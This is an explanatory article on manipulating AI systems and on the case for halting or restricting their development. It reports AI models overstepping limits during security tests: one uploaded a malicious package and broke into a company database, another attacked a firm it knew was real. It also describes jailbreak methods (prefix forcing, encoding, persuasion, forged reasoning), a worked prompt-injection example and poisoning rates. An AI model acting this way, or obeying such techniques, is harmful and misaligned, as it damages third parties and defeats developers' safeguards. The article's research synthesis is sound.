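# Manipulation of AI systems and the case for halting or restricting their development

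## What it means to manipulate an AI system, and what a developer can halt

Manipulating an AI system means deliberately getting it to act against the intentions of the people who built it or use it. An attacker can do this by wording a request cleverly, hiding instructions in a web page the system will read, planting text in the data it learns from, or altering the trained system itself. The problem is older than today's chatbots. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, after less than a day because users had corrupted it through their conversations. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists the case among real-world attacks.

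AI systems can now do far more than Tay could, including writing software and operating computers, and some people argue that developers should stop building or releasing systems that are both very capable and easy to manipulate. The question is a practical one. In June 2026 the US company Anthropic suspended its model Claude Fable 5 for all users after the government applied export controls to it over a reported way round its safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts. (Safeguards are everything meant to stop harmful use.)

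### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from data rather than from handwritten rules. Developers collect a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the strengths of the connections in an artificial neural network until the network predicts that text well. These strengths are called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. This first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts. It produces a "base model", which has absorbed whatever was in the text that the developer didn't filter out and has not yet been trained to withhold any of it.

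Models learn to refuse in the second stage, post-training. The developer trains the model to imitate examples of good answers, then has people compare its answers and trains it further towards the ones they preferred. Some of the training requests are dangerous, and for those the preferred answer is to decline. This changes how the model tends to respond but mostly leaves its knowledge in place. Developers would like to delete dangerous abilities outright, but that has "remained elusive technically", according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). Most attacks on refusals therefore try to get past the learned tendency to refuse and reach the ability that is still there.

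Developers therefore add safeguards outside the model. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. It can block harmless content or miss dangerous content, and the developer chooses which kind of mistake to tolerate. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" annoys honest programmers but lets fewer dangerous requests through. Developers also restrict who may use the model and monitor for patterns of abuse so that they can ban accounts.

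Manipulation can have more immediate effects when the model works as an agent, which takes actions as well as answering. An agent is a model plus software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model proposes the next action. A manipulated chatbot produces text that a person still has to use, while a manipulated agent may already have acted, for example by sending an email.

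The loop also takes in text from strangers. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of language models to a design in which data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. The user's order and the contents of a web page arrive as one stream of text, with no hard boundary between what the model should obey and what it should only read.

### Who does it, and where they get in

NIST sorts attackers by what they control, which gives four points of entry.

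| Attacker | What the attacker controls | NIST's term | Typical attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user | The requests | Query access | Jailbreak: a way of prompting that gets the model to do what its safeguards should block |
| A third party | Something the model reads, such as a web page or email | Resource control | Prompt injection: the model follows hidden instructions as if they came from its user |
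| Someone who reaches the training data | Some of the examples | Training data control | Data poisoning: the trained model misbehaves, often only when a trigger appears |
| Someone who holds or can alter the weights | The model itself | Model control | Removal of the refusal training, or a planted hidden behaviour |

The victim depends on the type of manipulation. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, so banning users does not stop it.

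Jailbreaks also vary in reach. A narrow one unblocks a specific request, while a universal one unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Much of the later argument depends on which kind an attacker has found.

Someone can gain model control, the last row of the table, without stealing anything, because developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that basic techniques cheaply remove the trained-in refusals of such models. Whoever runs a copy can also switch off any classifier, and the developer cannot patch that copy. Some companies let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples, which NIST also counts as a form of model control.

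### Manipulation is different from misalignment

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or methods its developer did not intend, without anyone having manipulated it. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI. Their "misuse" covers only the user, but manipulation can also come from a stranger who plants instructions in a web page.

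Two cases show the difference. Both involve Anthropic's Claude models, and both ended with break-ins at real organisations.

In the first case, people manipulated the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used the company's coding agent to target roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. The company judged with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They got around the training that should have made the model refuse by dividing the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent and telling the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

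Nobody was trying to cause the second. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise required a Claude model to retrieve a piece of secret text from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

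The two cases look more alike than the definitions suggest, since in both someone told the model something untrue and harm followed. But the espionage group lied to get the model to carry out the break-ins, whereas the testers' false statement was a mistake. The testers' mistake seems to explain less of the harm than one might expect. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the record with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model's actions did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. These findings come from Anthropic's analysis of its own models, though it has since signed an agreement with the evaluation group METR for an independent investigation.

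Cases like these help explain why public debate confuses attacks that people direct with those a model carries out undirected. Fortune (2025) relayed Anthropic's description of the espionage as a cyberattack "orchestrated predominantly by artificial intelligence". Eight months later, Fortune (2026) reported that the company's models had "hacked into three other organizations during testing". Both sentences present AI as the attacker, and neither shows that a human team was behind the espionage while nobody directed the test incidents. Anthropic has also had trouble classifying the test incidents, which it called closer to operational failures in July 2026. By September it had reclassified them as misalignment and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

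There are also better reasons for the confusion. Some defences work against both problems. Anthropic found that the classifiers it built to stop people misusing Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A single event can also involve both problems. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights.

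Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. This could happen because a system that reliably does what people ask is also more useful to people who want to misuse it.

The distinction also matters for arguments about halting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave two reasons for slower progress. AI is playing a growing part in building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither is a case of manipulation, so an argument for a slowdown based on jailbreaks needs separate premises.

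### What can be held back

"Halting AI" can refer to at least five different decisions.

A developer's most drastic option is to stop or delay training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Such a delay does not affect existing models.

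A developer can also limit how a finished model is used inside the company. Such limits are less visible from outside, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about systems that companies use only internally. Lotz describes one such limit, an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. Internal use also carries risks. The four break-ins happened during the kind of tests the company runs before release, so keeping those models from the public would not have prevented them.

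After general release, a company can still withdraw a model it hosts, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

The remaining two decisions concern particular users and particular abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, illustrate both. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that limit the use of its cybersecurity abilities.

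None of these decisions replaces the others. If every company stopped training new models, attackers could still manipulate the existing ones. If a company blocks public access to an ability, someone who steals the model's weights could still use it. It helps to reserve "halt" for stopping the training of more capable models, either for a period or until some condition is met, and to use "restriction" for limits on who may use a model, what it may do or when it is released, while work on it continues.

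### The argument in four steps

The case for holding a system back because people can manipulate it goes like this:

1. The system could do grave harm if someone turned it to that end.
2. Someone can turn it to that end at a price attackers would pay.
3. No lesser measure brings the risk down enough.
4. So the developer should hold the system back.

The first three steps must all be true of the same system at the same time. A weak model fails the first step even if anyone can jailbreak it, and a powerful model may fail the second if breaking it costs more than an attacker would spend.

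The second step specifies the effort manipulation takes because the mere possibility of manipulation does not distinguish one system from another. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, covering models released up to October 2025, but the effort required varied. For requests about biological misuse, an expert jailbroke one model in ten minutes using a publicly known flaw, while another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new technique. A task that takes an expert seven hours might deter an amateur but not a state, so the second step also depends on who the attacker is.

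The third step is harder to define, because what counts as a "lesser" measure depends on the proposal. If the proposal is to withdraw one ability from the public, the lesser measure is a better classifier. If it is to halt training, the lesser measures include every restriction described above, and an advocate has to show that a model would be too dangerous even if access to it were tightly restricted. Someone might steal the weights, for instance, or an insider might abuse them. This is hard to show from the risk of manipulation alone, and advocates often also rely on worries about misalignment.

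People who favour a halt accept all four steps and apply the conclusion to training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is close to this position. Its first option is a mandatory temporary pause on improving the capabilities of frontier models, including internal ones. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the underlying reason: developers need to make enough safety progress at each stage before they build the next, and that progress takes time. The essay is mainly about the risk of AIs destroying humanity, but its reasoning also applies to safeguards if they also take longer to build than the abilities they guard.

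People who would base restraint on a model's safeguards accept the first two steps for some models and would decide the third model by model. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can misuse a system depends on its safeguards and on how developers test them. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Part of his disagreement is therefore with the third step.

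This position needs a way to settle the question, and the usual proposal is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds. An "inability" case shows that the model lacks the dangerous capability, which contradicts the first step. A "red teamed" case reports how hard testers found it to get past the safeguards, which is evidence about the second. They acknowledge that more research is needed to translate that difficulty into an overall level of risk, which a rule tying release to the strength of safeguards would have to do.

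People who would continue development accept the second step of the argument with little reservation, because attackers have always found ways into software, but they reject the third. NIST takes no position on halting, but its advice fits their view. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the surrounding application so that an attacker who controls the model's output can do little damage.

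They also object to the fourth step. In its account of the espionage campaign, Anthropic asked why anyone should keep developing models that people can misuse in this way, and answered that the same abilities are crucial for defence. The company sells those models, so it has an interest in the answer, but the fourth step does have a gap. It follows from the other three only if holding the system back would reduce the danger. It might not, if defenders lose more than attackers do or if a less careful developer soon builds the same thing. UK AISI points out that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability has historically fallen quickly, which suggests that holding back one company's model would delay the danger rather than remove it.

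## How users and outsiders manipulate models through what they read

The case for holding a system back depends partly on how easily attackers can manipulate it. Most attackers can use only text, which they either send to the model directly or leave where the model will read it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but text alone is often enough to get around that training, and researchers now have a fairly good explanation of why.

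### Why refusal training leaves gaps

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and researchers still rely on them. One is competition between the aims of training, which include continuing text plausibly, following instructions and avoiding harm. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a request that sets them against each other. For example, an attacker might ask the model to begin its answer with a particular enthusiastic phrase. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions like this one, so the model writes the phrase. Almost nobody writes an enthusiastic opening and then declines, so a refusal is now a very unlikely continuation, and the model goes on to answer. The particular opening mattered, because GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers when Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with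 a plain greeting.

The other cause is that pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model gains abilities that its safety training never addressed. For example, large models learn from the internet to read Base64, an encoding that makes ordinary text look like a random string of letters and digits. Safety training probably contained no dangerous requests in that form, so a model could understand an encoded request and answer it without its refusal training taking effect.

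Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to build attacks, which they tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, among the leading models of early 2023. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests drawn from the companies' own safety testing, and on more than 96 percent overall. Those models are long out of date, but the prediction that making models larger would not solve the problem is still relevant. Wei and colleagues argued that competing aims come from what the training rewards, and that a larger model may gain new abilities faster than anyone extends safety training to cover them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to this mismatch and tests whether techniques that a model resists one at a time will work in combination, on the theory that the combination falls outside anything the safety training covered.

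*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal training mostly affects how an answer starts. A model writes one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of a word. In the Llama and Gemma models the paper studied, safety training had changed the probabilities of the first few tokens much more than those of later tokens.

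Two of their experiments show how much depends on those tokens. In one, they forced Llama-2-7B, a base model with no refusal training, to start its answers with an apology and a refusal, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to 2.1 percent. In the other, they gave safety-trained models the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let them continue, and the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

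Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training teaches a model to refuse only at the start of an answer. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that begin explaining a crime and then stop to refuse. When the model later learns from ratings of its own answers, it already opens with a refusal to harmful requests nearly every time, so it almost never produces the bad openings it could learn to recover from.

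*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a mathematical version of this. Suppose that, given the first part of a refusal, a base model already assigns the next token a probability above 1 − ε. Then the gradient of the model's predictions at that position, which determines how far a training step can move them, is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). If ε is tiny, training on the later part of a refusal barely changes the model, and the learning concentrates at the start. Real models fit the assumption only loosely. In the paper's measurements, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled around one half.

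Their account also predicts that an attacker can turn a model away from refusing at any point in an answer. When they inserted a short harmful phrase into the middle of a refusal, the model could go on to give a harmful answer, even if it had already refused at length. Teaching a model to write longer refusals would therefore not be enough.

These experiments require control over part of the model's answer. Anyone running an open-weight model has that control, but a visitor to a chat website doesn't. Some companies used to let programmers write the start of an answer themselves. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes often about these attacks, notes that Anthropic removed this feature in its 4.6 models.

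Later research has mostly confirmed the finding but also complicated it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm in a model's internal state become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, so the model seems to detect the harm without acting on it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which as few as 5 percent of a model's neurons accounted for over 90 percent of the causal effect on safety behaviour. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the shallowness of current safety training as a known fact, though its method tries to use that shallowness for defence.

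Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, but *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found little sign that four open-weight models used it to reconsider whether to refuse a request. A simple detector that read a model's internal state at the first token of its thinking predicted whether it would eventually refuse with 76 to 88 percent accuracy. Once the first fifth of the thinking was in place, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. The models did write sentences that looked like second thoughts, but about 74 percent of these came after the outcome had settled. Switching the thinking on did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

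*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) instead finds that, in the reasoning models it examines, the internal signal for refusal persists through most of the thinking and then drops sharply just before the answer. The two studies used different models, which may explain the disagreement. Neither shows what happens in the largest commercial systems, and the models that Ri and colleagues tested had at most 20 billion parameters.

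### The main kinds of jailbreak

Most jailbreaks use one or more of four approaches.

False framing makes a request seem acceptable. The attacker may present it as fiction or research, or claim a job that would justify it, as the espionage group did when it told Claude that it was working for a security firm. This mainly exploits competing aims, because the false story makes helping look like the right response.

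Disguised wording changes only the form of a request, by encoding it, translating it, using unusual synonyms or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. It mainly exploits the mismatch in coverage.

Gradual escalation starts with a harmless request and moves towards the real target over several turns, so that each request is only slightly worse than one the model has already answered. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites published tests from 2024 and 2025 that report average success rates of 84 to 94 percent for this approach.

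Attackers can automate the search for prompts that get past a model's refusals. An attacker who has the weights can run an optimisation to find a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes a refusal unlikely when added to a request. An attacker without the weights can have a second language model write a prompt, read the reply and revise. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, did this to two small open-weight models. Each target took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card. Estimates of attack effort in expert hours, like those from UK AISI, leave out whatever an attacker can automate.

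Researchers disagree about how well a prompt that jailbreaks one model works on another. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, describe such prompts as often transferable. But when Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten one defended model and tried each once on another model behind the same defence, only 7 percent worked. The wording of a jailbreak may therefore be quite specific to its target, even if the method that produced it is general.

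### What repeated tries add

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Models choose each token partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal one time and an answer the next. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model refuses a certain request 99 times in 100, the chance that 300 tries all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the attacker succeeds about 95 percent of the time. If the developer cuts the chance that a single try succeeds from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, an attacker making 300 tries succeeds only 26 percent of the time, but 3,000 tries bring the figure back to 95 percent. Making that many tries is a real obstacle for a person typing by hand but may not be for a program.

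Real attacks depart from this formula in several ways, most importantly because some requests succeed more often than others. If half the requests in a set succeed 2 percent of the time and the other half never succeed, the average success rate per try is still 1 percent, but after 300 tries at each request the attacker has broken only about half of the set.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from 159 harmful requests to several leading models. Success on each request rose as the formula predicts. The average over the requests rose much more slowly, because a few requests that very rarely succeeded held it down. For most of the models the average followed a power law, meaning that the shortfall from complete success shrank in proportion to the number of attempts, k, raised to a fixed negative power.

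In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. In tests on five small open-weight models, with up to 10,000 tries per request, the exponent drifted as the number of tries grew. In Biroli's mathematical model, the attacker's failure rate falls increasingly fast relative to any fixed power law. If that holds for larger models, a developer who measures a few hundred tries and extends the curve will overestimate how well the model resists a very persistent attacker.

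In an experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, an undefended Qwen model complied with 34 percent of harmful requests on a single standard prompt. Ten tries succeeded 74 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 98 percent expected if every request had shared that rate and the tries had been independent. The attacker gained little from reading the model's replies. On a sample of 100 requests, it succeeded on 72 when it could read them and 70 when it couldn't.

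A refusal also makes later attacks in the same conversation less likely to succeed. Jordan cites a study in which attacks succeeded in 54.7 percent of conversations overall but in only 6.6 percent of those where the model's first response was a refusal. Part of that gap must be due to harder requests drawing refusals from the start. But Jordan also cites an experiment in which researchers planted refusals in the conversation, and attacks then succeeded less often. An attacker can avoid the effect by opening a new conversation.

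Repeated tries don't help if they are all the same. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a count of tries is meaningful only when either the prompt or the system's response varies. The variation can be simple. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which popularised this kind of attack, researchers made small random changes to each request and found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request.

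Grading mistakes add up over repeated tries, just as successes do. If an automatic checker wrongly counts 1 percent of failed tries as successes, then after 300 tries it will probably report a jailbreak even when none has occurred. The result also depends on the checker. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed on 100 percent of them when the checker looked only for the usual phrases of refusal, but on 50 percent when a language model judged the content of the answers. The researchers' own informal reading put the figure at 42 percent. A success rate after many tries is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what counted the successes.

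### Ordinary persuasion

Some manipulation needs no technical knowledge. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether techniques that salespeople use on people also work on a language model. They took seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was also one of the researchers, and for each wrote pairs of similar prompts, one with the principle and one without. In 28,000 conversations, they asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. The model complied 33.3 percent of the time without persuasion and 72.0 percent with it.

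The earlier test used GPT-4o mini, a small model that did no reasoning before it answered, and a harmless request, to call the user a jerk. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked three reasoning models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) for instructions to make six regulated substances. Over 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 percent.

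| Principle | What the prompt adds | 2025: GPT-4o mini asked for an insult | 2026: three reasoning models asked about regulated substances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | An expert makes or backs the request | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | The model first grants a milder request | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
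| Scarcity | Little time remains | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | Others commonly do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A family tie or shared identity | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

In 2026, the principles raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The models remained open to persuasion on average, although they sometimes detected the attempt to persuade them. One wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up".

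These results show less about the most dangerous requests than the headline numbers suggest. To measure a change, Meincke and colleagues sensibly picked substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain. The experiment therefore measured how far persuasion can move a model on borderline requests, but did not test requests that a model always refuses. The models were also the smaller ones in their makers' ranges.

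Persuasion may not explain all of it either. Meincke and colleagues call the pattern "parahuman" and suggest that models learned it from human writing and from raters who rewarded polite, cooperative answers. That seems plausible for authority or unity. The large effect of commitment may have a simpler explanation, since a model that has just answered one question tends to answer a similar one next. Gradual escalation exploits the same tendency.

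Jordan tested the opposite technique, which psychologists call door-in-the-face. The persuader makes an excessive request, gets a refusal and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 experiment on people, this raised agreement from 16.7 to 50.0 percent. Jordan tried it on nine models, using 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about some class of institution. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3 percent of the questions when asked directly and 65.8 percent after refusing a larger version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7 to 1.7 percent. Three other Claude models became more compliant, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 sol became less so.

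The models did not all move in the same direction, as they should have if they had simply absorbed human psychology. Jordan concludes that each technique has to be tested on each family of models. The method also failed on refused requests from public safety benchmarks, most of which were for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 percentage points. Changing what the user asked for had a much larger effect. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the refusal disappeared in 263 cases. A developer might well regard many of those answers as correct behaviour.

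### Prompt injection, step by step

In a prompt injection the attacker never speaks to the model. Here is a harmless example with an email assistant:

1. Ana asks her assistant to summarise the day's messages.
2. The software fetches the messages and adds their text to the model's input, below Ana's request.
3. One message, an advertisement from a shop, contains a sentence in white letters on a white background. It asks any AI assistant reading the message to finish with a pancake recipe. Ana can't see the sentence, but the model receives it like any other text.
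4. The model now has two instructions in one stream, and only one of them came from Ana.
5. If the model follows both, Ana gets a summary of her messages and a pancake recipe.

The shop only had to send an email. It didn't need a password or have to break into anything. If the assistant can also search Ana's old messages and send new ones, the hidden sentence could be an instruction to find a bank statement and forward it to a stranger. The danger is greatest when an agent has access to private data, reads material that outsiders can write, and can send information out. An email assistant needs all three to be useful. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, whose research is described below, cite a 2025 demonstration in which attackers used an emailed invitation to locate a target, steal data and turn on a boiler.

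Developers try to tell the model where each piece of text comes from. They put markers around it that label it as the user's message, the model's own reasoning or material from an outside tool, and they train the model to give each kind a different degree of authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these labels. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different labels and trained a simple detector to recognise the label from the model's internal state. Because the passages were the same, the detector could learn only the effect of the labels. They then took messages that real users had written and labelled them as material from a tool. The detector still rated them 76 to 88 percent "user", which means that how the text sounded had outweighed its label.

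Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, and they designed an attack to test it. They wrote text that imitated the model's private reasoning and concluded that answering was allowed, then added it to harmful requests. Six OpenAI models complied with 0 to 4 percent of the requests when these were sent alone or with standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, they complied with an average of 60 percent. The GPT-5 models complied less often than the older ones, at 17 to 52 percent.

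The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forgeries with absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60 percent of the time, against 63 percent for plausible ones. But when Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite the forgeries so that they made the same argument without sounding like the target's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. This is good evidence that the style itself causes the failure.

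They also tested an agent that had a private file, a web page to summarise and a way to upload data. Hidden commands on the page made most models upload the file 0 to 2 percent of the time, and one small model do so 26 percent of the time. With forged reasoning added, the rates rose to between 56 and 70 percent. In a further 1,000 attempts, they varied only the text around a fixed command. The agent obeyed 2 percent of the time when its internal state showed the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70 percent of the time when it showed the most. This result is weaker evidence of a cause than the rewriting experiment, because changing the surrounding text may have had other effects. The detector has also been tried on only four models, all with 120 billion parameters or fewer.

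A later study supports the same conclusion. Some companies send programmers an encrypted copy of a model's reasoning, which they can return in a later request. Willison describes how researchers got instructions into one of these copies and passed it to another model, which was then much more likely to follow them. After reporting the attacks to the companies, the researchers could no longer carry them out.

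If Ye and colleagues are right, a model that passes a test of prompt injection may only have learned to recognise the attacks in the test. They cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who found that human testers and attacks that adapt to the defence often reached success rates close to 100 percent on models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. Even when a test's low attack success rate is accurate, an attacker needs only one success. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards on, had stopped 89 percent of injections in tests where it operated a computer. Willison commented that in software security even 99 percent is a failing grade.

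### A false account that nobody meant as an attack

A model that knows its situation only through text can also go wrong because the text is mistaken. This happened in the four Claude break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, where the prompts wrongly said the models were in a simulation without internet access. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an outside company that ran the tests had left the models connected by mistake.

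Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on July 30, and the fourth came out later. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company first used an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but this search missed the fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. So the behaviour was rare, although most of those transcripts may have given the model no opportunity for it.

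The prompts told these models something very close to the false framing that attackers use on purpose, and this seems to have affected how the models interpreted what they saw. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, discovered that its target was real but explained the discovery away. A model can evidently keep believing a false story after seeing contrary facts if it can fit those facts into the story. This is a reason to doubt that a more perceptive model will see through a lie about its surroundings.

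However, the incidents are a poor guide to what an outsider could achieve with the same story, because Anthropic ran the models without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with its released versions, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic's reruns of Claude Mythos 5 also suggested that the false account can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that supports this, which UK AISI reported on August 4. Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which UK AISI had deliberately given it access to.

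## How training data and model weights are tampered with

Someone who tampers with a model's training data or weights changes the model for everyone who uses that copy. The damage is harder to repair than that from a jailbreak or prompt injection, which works on one conversation at a time.

### What data poisoning plants

Attackers usually poison training data to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, appears in its input. They write documents that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want and get them into the training data, for instance by posting them on websites that developers scrape. A model trained to predict this text learns that the behaviour follows the trigger. If the trigger appears nowhere else, the rest of the data does little to weaken that association.

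Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because testers don't know the trigger that activates it. On inputs without the trigger, a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. That would make larger models harder to poison, since they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on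 half and double that amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless, since the trigger was only meant to make the model produce gibberish. The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. Training on 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. Under the old assumption of 0.1 percent, the attacker would have needed 260 million tokens.

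Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This time they tried to plant a more serious behaviour, which was to comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. But an attacker at this stage has to get access to data that the developer or its contractors produce, which is presumably harder than putting up a web page.

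It is unclear how far the pre-training result generalizes. Gibberish is easy to plant and measure, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or get past safeguards. The study did not test whether the pre-training backdoors would survive post-training, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models. Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must choose their documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. It thinks attackers' main obstacle has always been getting any particular document into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed.

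### Whether poison gets in and stays in

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that obstacle is for someone who posts comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of pages in a large web crawl. When they inserted text into saved copies of those pages, 71.9 percent of it survived the step that extracts plain text, and 5.5 percent of what remained passed the filters for low-quality pages. The chance that a planted comment reaches the training data is therefore

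0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 percent. To land 250 documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. The estimate rests on one public filtering pipeline, and Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, whose spam protection might stop many of the comments.

Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training text of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. When these comments made up 0.1 percent of the text, the largest model favoured the chosen company 71.5 percent of the time, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. After ordinary post-training, this gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3, and larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

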